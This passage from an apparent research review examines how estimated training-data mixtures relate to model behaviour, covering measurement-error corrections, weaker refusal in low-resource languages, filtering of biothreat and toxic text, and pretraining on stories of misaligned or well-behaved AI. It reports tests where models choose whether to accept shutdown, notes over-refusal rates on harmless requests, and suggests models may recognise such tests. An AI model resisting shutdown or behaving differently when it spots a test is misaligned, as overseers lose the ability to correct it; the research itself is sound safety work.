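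Multiplying the Japanese share by the size of each model's training data makes the variable differ between models but doesn't solve the problem. If $c$ is the Japanese share of Common Crawl and $D_i$ is the total number of training tokens for model $i$, then $\log(cD_i) = \log c + \log D_i$. The first term is the same for every model, so the estimated effect would be that of total training data, wrongly labelled as the effect of Japanese data.

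Common Crawl's shares vary between languages, so they might help explain why a single model is better at French than at Thai. But they can be far from the shares in a model's training data. Common Crawl has more than twice as much Russian as Chinese (9.8% and 4.1%), while Takase and Honda estimate that Qwen 3's data has nearly 40 times as much Chinese as Russian.

Combining many models and languages in one study can hide the problem. Ten models tested in ten languages give 100 scores but only ten different Common Crawl shares. A good fit would show that models generally do better in languages that are common on the web. To check whether the fit also reflects any differences between models, the researcher can give each language its own intercept. The Common Crawl variable then drops out, because it varies only between languages.

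### Toxic text in GPT-2

Luo and colleagues' experiment with toxic text shows an estimate working well. They trained three GPT-2 models on about 12 billion tokens each, replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of a fixed mixture with text from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset. They added a toxic category to the classifier and then estimated each model's mixture from its output:

| True toxic share | Estimate | Error |
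|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9% | +2.9 points |
| 10% | 12.0% | +2.0 points |
| 20% | 22.7% | +2.7 points |

The best-fit line of estimated share on true share has a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of 2.5 percentage points. A constant error in an explanatory variable changes a regression's intercept but not its slope, so using the estimates to explain a difference between these models would give almost the right answer.

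The estimated levels are less trustworthy. The line implies that a model trained on no toxic text would have an estimated share of 2.5%, but the experiment included no such model to check this. The estimates also distort ratios, so an error that does no harm on one scale can cause bias on another. The true share in the last model is four times that in the first, but the estimated share is only 2.9 times as large. A researcher who converted the estimates to log ratios of toxic to other text would find the models closer together than they are, and would overstate the effect of toxic text by about a quarter.

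The conditions were also unusually favourable. The three models had the same architecture and, apart from the toxic text, the same data sources, and nobody had fine-tuned them. The toxic text came from a single dataset of about 100,000 sentences, so even the first model must have trained on each sentence many times. Toxic text scattered across forums and comment sections would be harder to recognise. The same method did much worse in the earlier test on a book-heavy mixture.

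Using these estimates to explain how often a model writes toxic text would also be circular. Each estimate is a corrected count of toxic text in the model's output, so it would be related to that frequency whatever the training data contained.

### Japanese training and Japanese scores

Takase and Honda's regression is closer to what an outsider would face, because the models come from several developers and most of the shares are unknown. Takase and Honda wanted to know whether continual pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on one language, is a cheaper way to teach a model about Japanese culture than training from scratch.

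For each model, they averaged the scores on three tests of Japanese cultural knowledge and compared this average with the logarithm of Japanese training compute, which they define as the number of parameters times the number of Japanese tokens. To estimate the Japanese tokens in a base model, they multiplied its total training tokens by their estimate of the Japanese share. Scores rise with the logarithm of Japanese compute, which accounts for 57% of the variation between models (R² = 0.57). They conclude that continual pretraining follows about the same trend as training from scratch, so it takes about as much Japanese compute to reach a given score.

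The regression supports the idea that models trained on more Japanese know more about Japan. Random error in the estimated Japanese shares probably didn't shrink the slope much, because the shares differ so widely. The estimate for LLM-jp is too low by a factor of 1.35, but the estimates range over a factor of 45.

It can't show how much of the fit comes from the estimated shares. For a model with $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and a Japanese share $s$,

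$$\log(\text{Japanese compute}) = \log N + \log D + \log s$$

Several of the points are models of different sizes from the same family, with the same estimated share, and larger models score higher on most tests, so a random number in place of $s$ might still produce a respectable fit. The regression also uses only four estimated shares, one each for Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Sarashina 2.2 and LLM-jp. A better test would enter $\log(ND)$ and $\log s$ as separate variables. It would also help to have the R-squared for total compute against the cultural scores, which Takase and Honda don't report. The 0.60 they give for total compute is for a different outcome, translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

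The conclusion about cost is more fragile, because it depends on the number of Japanese tokens in each base model. Three of the continually pretrained models start from Qwen 2.5, and all three use the same estimate of 144 billion tokens. ABEJA, a Japanese company, added 70 billion more, and the average score rose from 53.7 to 68.0. The table shows how the apparent efficiency of that training changes with the estimate:

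| Japanese tokens in Qwen 2.5 | Increase from the added 70 billion | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 72 billion | A factor of 1.97 | 48 points |
| 144 billion (the estimate) | A factor of 1.49 | 83 points |
| 288 billion | A factor of 1.24 | 151 points |

For comparison, the 13-billion-parameter LLM-jp model scores 24 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B with 5.4 times the estimated Japanese compute, or about 33 points per tenfold increase. On these figures, continual pretraining appears to be compute-efficient after all. This compares only two pairs of models, and fine-tuning may account for some of the gains, but it shows that the regression leaves the question of compute efficiency largely unresolved.

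*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024) independently supports the broader finding, using token counts from technical reports and model cards rather than estimates. Saito and colleagues tested 35 base models on 19 benchmarks and reduced the scores to a few underlying factors. One factor reflects general ability, and another mainly reflects performance on questions about Japan and translation into Japanese. Across 25 models, the Japanese factor rose with the compute spent on Japanese text but was only weakly related to the compute spent on English text. Both compute measures include the number of parameters, so model size alone can't explain the contrast. Saito and colleagues also excluded fine-tuned models, which Takase and Honda did not. Their design is the better one when enough developers disclose their token counts.

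### Corrections and their conditions

Statisticians have several methods for correcting measurement error, most of them developed for studies of diet and health. All of them need what *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* calls "additional information" beyond the main data. For training mixtures, that information has to come from open-corpus models, a second estimate or an explicit assumption.

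**Calibration on open-corpus models.** The researcher runs the estimation method on models with known mixtures, fits a line that predicts the true share from the estimate, and applies it to the estimates for the other models. The predictions then replace the raw estimates in the regression. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, the calibration must include all the important covariates, and the relation must be linear with constant scatter, after taking logarithms if necessary.

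The main obstacle is the shortage of open-corpus models. Luo and colleagues' tests cover five different general-purpose mixtures. For code, the best line through them is

$$\text{true share} = 0.9 + 0.56 \times \text{estimate}$$

A closed model with an estimate of 20% would then have a corrected share of 12%. But one of the five, Amber, has far more code than the rest. Without Amber, the line has a slope of 1.47 and the corrected share is 21%. Closed models may also have different errors from open ones, and adding more open models would not fix that. *A method for sensitivity analysis to assess the effects of measurement error* (Agogo, van der Voet and colleagues, 2016) addresses a similar situation in nutrition, with several poorly measured exposures and validation data from outside the study. Following its approach, a researcher would vary the assumed size of the errors and check whether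 the conclusion still holds.

Estimates for different models trained on the same mixture can serve as repeated measurements, and their spread shows how large the random error is. The spread doesn't include any error the estimates share, such as the 20 points on the Pile.

**A second estimate as an instrument.** Suppose there are two estimates of the same share, $w_1$ and $w_2$, with unrelated errors. Then

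$$b = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(w_2,y)}{\mathrm{cov}(w_2,w_1)}$$

In the earlier example, the true variance is 100 and $b$ is 0.5, so the formula gives $50/100 = 0.5$, while ordinary regression gives 0.3. The second estimate can be too high for every model, or understate the differences between models, as long as it correlates with the true share and its errors are unrelated to the first estimate's errors and to the outcome.

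Two runs of the same method with different prompts don't qualify, because they use the same classifier and so share its errors. If the errors had a covariance of 30, the formula would give $50/130 = 0.38$. Estimates from the tokenizer and from generated text are more independent of each other, and the pair might work for language shares. It wouldn't work for models that reuse an old tokenizer, because the merge list doesn't reflect later changes in the mixture. With a few dozen models, a second estimate that is only weakly related to the true share also gives very unstable results.

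**Simulated added error.** If the size of the random error is known, the researcher can add more of it, measure how the slope shrinks, and extrapolate back to zero error. In the same example, the slope is 0.305 with the original error, 0.219 with twice the error variance and 0.171 with three times as much. A quadratic curve through these values gives 0.43 at zero error, which is much closer to the true 0.5 but still too low. The result depends on the choice of curve and on having the right error variance. For shares, it is best to add the error to log ratios so that no simulated share is negative.

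**Bounds.** If only one explanatory variable has errors and they are random, the true slope lies between the measured slope and the measured slope divided by R-squared, apart from sampling error. For Takase and Honda's regression, that range is 1 to 1.75 times the measured slope. Calculating these bounds doesn't require knowing the size of the errors, but the bounds are wide when the fit is poor. With an R-squared of 0.1, the upper bound is ten times the measured slope. If developers disclose only a range for each model, the researcher can repeat the regression across all the values in those ranges and report the highest and lowest slopes.

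None of these methods makes weak evidence stronger. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that a correction can remove the bias but makes the estimate more variable. Suppose the measured slope is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.12. Dividing both by $\lambda = 0.61$ gives a slope of 0.49 with a standard error of 0.20, so its significance is unchanged. If $\lambda$ could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, the corrected slope could range from 0.38 to 0.75 before accounting for sampling error.

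Curved relationships are harder still. Liu and colleagues found that a code share of 15% to 25% gave the best balance between coding and language tests, and errors in the estimated shares tend to flatten such a peak. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of a blinded comparison of methods of correcting for such errors in curved relationships, so better advice on which to use may soon be available.

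A small experiment is often more convincing than a correction. Liu and colleagues tested two of their findings by training 460-million-parameter models on mixtures they chose themselves. Each model took about six hours to train on eight H100 processors. The results mostly matched the regressions, although one measure of truthfulness was slightly better at 50% web text than at 30%, contrary to the predicted trend. Small models may behave differently from large ones, but in an experiment like this the mixture is known exactly, and researchers can change one source while keeping the others in proportion.

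### What a study should report

A reader can judge a regression on estimated shares only if the study includes the following:

- The text that each share describes (the tokenizer's, the collected corpus, the sampled text or the model's output), with the training stage and the unit.
- The origin of each share, including any that the researcher carried over from another model, and the number of different values that remain.
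- The error of the method on open-corpus models, for the domain in question and across models, instead of overlap accuracy alone.
- Whether the estimate and the outcome come from the same model version or the same output.
- What the share is relative to, such as code in place of web text.
- The slope with and without controls for size, total training data and release date, with the share as a separate variable from compute.
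- Standard errors that allow for related models, and the range of slopes after leaving out one developer at a time.
- The slope before and after correction, with the assumed reliability and a plausible range for it.

For example, a study might report that an estimated code share 10 percentage points higher, with web text lower by the same amount, is associated with a score 3 points higher, with a standard error of 1.4 across 12 developers. If the reliability of the estimated code share is between 0.4 and 0.8, the corrected effect is 3.8 to 7.5 points. Excluding the largest developer lowers the corrected effect to 1 to 2 points.

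## How well training data explains safety findings

Safety researchers often explain a model's behaviour by its training data. On this view, a model answers more harmful requests in Yoruba because it was trained on little Yoruba, has dangerous knowledge of biology because its corpus contained the relevant papers, or acts like a hostile AI because the web is full of stories about hostile AIs. To judge such an explanation, one has to ask where the exposure figure came from, whether exposure differed between the models compared, and whether anyone changed it in an experiment. The answers are much better for some explanations than for others:

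| Finding to explain | Usual source of the exposure figure | Did exposure vary between models? | Did an experiment change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker safety in languages with little text | Common Crawl or a general list of languages | Rarely | Only the safety training |
| Hazardous knowledge and toxic output | The researchers' own corpus | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned choices | The researchers' own corpus | Yes | Yes |

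### Languages with little training text

Many models refuse fewer harmful requests in less common languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open-weight models on 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages. These are the percentages refused:

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
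|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

"High-resource" here means a language makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, and "low-resource" means less than 0.1%. Aziz and colleagues used this proxy because, as Islam and Zaman found, developers seldom publish the actual language shares of their training data. But the proxy is the same for every model, so it can't explain why Gemma refused more than twice as often as the other two in low-resource languages.

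This explanation dates back to at least 2023, when *All Languages Matter* found that the languages with the most unsafe responses, including Bengali, Hindi, Japanese and Arabic, were generally those with the least pretraining data. Aziz and colleagues count Japanese as high-resource, so whether a language counts as high- or low-resource depends partly on which languages a study compares.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, went further and changed the safety training. They translated the same safety examples into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, trained Llama 2 7B on them, and measured the percentage of relevant answers that were harmful:

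| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Trained on translated example answers | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning on translated preferences | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

The gap in harmful rate between high-resource and low-resource languages was small before safety training and grew with it. Shen and colleagues traced the problem to pretraining. Their safety data covered every language, yet training on its example answers lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages and only 10 in low-resource ones. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, instead attributes the problem to a bias towards high-resource languages in alignment training.

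That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Shen and colleagues used one machine translation model for all the languages, and it probably translated worse into Igbo or Kamba than into French, so the low-resource safety examples may have been poorer. The base model's similar harmful rates in high- and low-resource languages are also less informative than they look, because the harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers. The base model gave relevant answers to only 33% of requests in high-resource languages and 25% in low-resource ones.

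Aziz and colleagues found evidence for the rival explanation inside the models. From activations in high-resource languages, they computed a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The same direction separated them in low-resource languages, with an AUC above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. Strengthening the signal along this direction restored refusal in many cases. So pretraining had often taught the models enough of a language to distinguish harmful requests, but this didn't lead to refusal. This evidence isn't decisive either, because harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along the direction, and the reason could be that pretraining included too little text in those languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a more severe loss in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili,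 where harmful prompts kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal in most combinations of language and model.

Other recent work shows that the language of the safety data matters. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety examples in high-resource languages don't reliably carry over to other languages unless the developer adds examples in those languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for 12 European languages, with small models doing worst. Neither study varied pretraining, so neither rules out a role for it.

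Open-corpus models allow a comparison in which the pretraining languages are known and very different, since Olmo 3's web text is English and Apertus's is highly multilingual. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested the chat versions of both, among other models, on 200 harmful requests and their translations into as many as 59 other languages. They also recorded how often each model refused harmless requests with similar wording:

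| Model | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

On translated requests, the first Apertus models were hardly safer than Olmo, even though their pretraining covered far more languages. Their safety gap between English and other languages was much smaller, which fits the pretraining explanation. But on a second set of 500 requests, the gap was 8 points for Olmo, 6 for the smaller Apertus model and 11 for the larger one. The models also differ in size and safety training, so the comparison can't establish whether pretraining explains the gap. It does show that broad language coverage in pretraining doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in those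 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that adding their own multilingual safety data improved safety in languages other than English.

Poor comprehension makes all of these numbers harder to interpret. According to *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt, but some of their answers were harmless only because the models hadn't understood the request. Such a model would seem unsafe if researchers counted refusals but safe if they counted harmful answers. Aya 101's developers had deliberately included Yoruba in its training, so whether a language was included is a poor measure of a model's exposure to it.

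*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) treats pretraining coverage and safety-training coverage as separate hypotheses, and says that testing them requires training information for each language and controlled comparisons. The obvious design would compare four models, pretrained on either more or less Yoruba text and safety-trained with or without Yoruba examples. None of the studies above used this design. Until someone does, the label "low-resource" helps identify where models tend to fail but only weakly explains why.

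### Hazardous knowledge and toxic text

For dangerous scientific knowledge, researchers have run the experiment. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter had up to two stages:

1. A list of technical terms flagged any document that contained at least two of them.
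2. A classifier read the flagged documents and cleared those that only resembled the target material.

The strong filter used only the first filtering step, and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining stage and 9.4% in the final training stage. The weak filter added the classifier in the final training stage, which reduced removals there to 5.0%. Both filtered models trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one, so they repeated some of the remaining text.

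O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge of dangerous biology by proxy, using a public set of multiple-choice questions. Guessing can inflate the raw scores, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this harder version, and showed no apparent decline in general knowledge. They still lacked the biology knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text.

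This is strong evidence that the removed documents were the source of the knowledge. The durability is less certain. In *DETER* (2026), which filtered medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to 1 billion parameters, the largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical text after training on only 100,000 tokens of it. Predicting medical text is easier than answering specialist questions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also questions whether the missing information alone explains the durability that O'Brien and colleagues observed.

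An outsider's estimate of the mixture would probably have missed the cause. In the weak version, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of scientific text about the same. Two models can therefore have equal shares of academic papers but very different knowledge of dangerous biology. Developers' descriptions rarely supply the missing information. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering for harmful content, sexual material and personal data, but doesn't report how much text this removed.

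Toxic language works differently. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained each version twice with different random seeds. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for text the models generated, before and after two kinds of post-training:

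| Stage | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Adding toxic text to the training data made the base model more toxic but the post-trained model less toxic. Li and colleagues think this is because the model forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which post-training can suppress. Simple classifiers did detect toxicity more accurately from the activations of models trained on 4chan text. However, the toxicity score after preference training was slightly worse with 20% toxic text than with 10%.

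This reversal is a serious problem for any regression on an estimated toxic share, because the slope would be positive for base models and negative for chat models even if every estimate were exactly right. The GPT-2 experiment in the previous section recovered differences in toxic share well, but only for models without post-training.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works for biology but not reliably for toxicity. A model can learn a precise fact only from the few documents that contain it, whereas being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. They present this as speculation, but it fits both experiments. It also suggests that training data explains what a model knows better than it explains how the model behaves.

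### Text about AI

A simple relation between training data and misaligned behaviour would be surprising, because misalignment concerns what a model does rather than what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly because their training data describes AIs behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary data, one on data with nearly all discussion of AI removed, and two on data with about 1% extra synthetic text, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

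The test consists of short scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the first set of 2,671 questions, which came from articles and podcasts. None covered the second set of 1,503, which came from textbooks. These are the percentages of misaligned choices by the base models:

| Change to the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
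|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Text about AI clearly affected the models' choices, but the evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Adding text about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points, to about the 50% expected from random guessing, and had no effect on the textbook questions. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about hostile robots, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the negative stories.

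Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with ordinary data still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The gap between them narrowed from 36 points before post-training to 25 points after it. The model trained with bad examples was then better aligned than the one trained with ordinary data, similar to what Li and colleagues found for toxic text.

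In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In these comments, which made up 0.55% of the tokens, an assistant judges what it has just read against a written set of values. All versions of the model then received the same post-training. On moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, the comments reduced risky choices by about 2 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 18 points in one with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

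The improvement appeared in the dilemmas only when the example answers used in post-training expressed the same persona as the comments. With ordinary answers to the same prompts, the benefit shrank. Raising the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% reduced harmful answers but had little effect on the dilemmas. An outsider who knew all of the pretraining data would therefore still predict the wrong result for some of these models without information about the post-training.

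The two studies got different results on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout. Minder and colleagues found no improvement on the dilemmas when they added their comments only near the end. This may be because Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents about scenarios like each article question, so adding them late could teach something close to the answers, while Minder and colleagues tested values in unfamiliar situations.

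*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) makes it more plausible that early pretraining influences the character traits of the finished model. It found internal directions for these traits early in pretraining, and directions taken from an early checkpoint could still steer the finished chat model. The result also held on Apertus. The paper does not identify which training documents produce the traits.

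### Experiments compared with correlations

Testing the same idea on GPT, Claude and Gemini would require estimating how much text about AI is in each model's training data and relating that amount to the model's misaligned choices. No method described so far has a category for text about AI, let alone separate categories for good and bad AI behaviour. The amounts that mattered in the experiments were about 1% and 0.55% of the tokens, which LLMSurgeon couldn't detect because its errors on small domains were larger than that.

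Newer models probably have both more text about AI in their data and newer safety training, so even with better estimates of the training data, a correlation would not separate their effects. The experiments avoid this problem by holding everything else fixed, including post-training.

Tice and colleagues' model trained on ordinary data came from O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining run, so an oddity in that run would affect both studies. Each model took about 20,000 H100 hours, which was too much compute for Tice and colleagues to repeat runs with different seeds. Adding good examples also lowered average performance on general tests by up to 4 percentage points, so the models differed in ability as well as alignment.

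### What a corpus search adds

If a corpus is public, a researcher can check whether the text an explanation relies on exists, how common it is and where it came from. These checks can rule out an explanation with little effort. For example, if a model has an unusual habit and a thorough search finds nothing like it in the pretraining data, post-training is the more likely source.

The counts depend heavily on the search method. Tice and colleagues' word lists flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data as related to AI or to hostile non-human minds. That share seems too high for ordinary web text, so the lists probably caught many documents that mention AI only in passing. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier cleared nearly half of what their term list had flagged in the data for the final training stage. Minder and colleagues used a classifier from the start and rated 5.5% of the tokens in an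 Olmo 3 sample as harmful. A study that uses such a figure should report the search terms and how many of the flagged documents a reader would agree were correctly flagged.

Searches also miss text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, and that early language models sometimes had knowledge that their training data didn't seem to contain. A search that labels whole documents can overlook the few sentences responsible for what a model learned.

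Even a perfect count only shows that the model could have learned something. Tice and colleagues began their filtering experiment with a count, but their evidence came from training a second model without the flagged text. When retraining is too expensive, the next best approach is to compare cases within one model. Apertus would suit the language question well because a researcher could count the pretraining text and safety examples in each language and see which better predicts refusal. The two counts probably rise together, so the most informative languages would be those with a lot of one and little of the other.

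### From small open models to frontier models

These experiments used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and it isn't clear whether the effects would be larger or smaller in a frontier model. Minder and colleagues' effect grew ninefold between their two models, but the larger model was also trained on more data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that the effects could instead be smaller in larger models. It found that sufficiently large models cope well with junk data and can extract useful information from very noisy text. If this also holds for hazardous material, a large model could learn from the documents that a filter misses even when a small model couldn't. *DETER* warns that its trends may not extend to larger models or to truly dangerous knowledge.

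Post-training differs even more than size does. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and Minder and colleagues' standard recipe used 300,000 single-turn conversations. Minder and colleagues note that some developers now use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Nobody knows whether a 25-point difference would persist after that much reinforcement learning. In Minder and colleagues' tests, further training on chemistry text weakened the models' values, and mixing in 5% of the earlier safety data mostly restored them.

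Small models also limit what researchers can measure. Both studies of misaligned behaviour relied on questions with two written options, because the models couldn't carry out long tasks with tools. Choosing the right option is weak evidence that a model would behave well over hours of unsupervised work. A frontier model may also recognise the questions as a test, particularly if its training data includes the articles they are based on.
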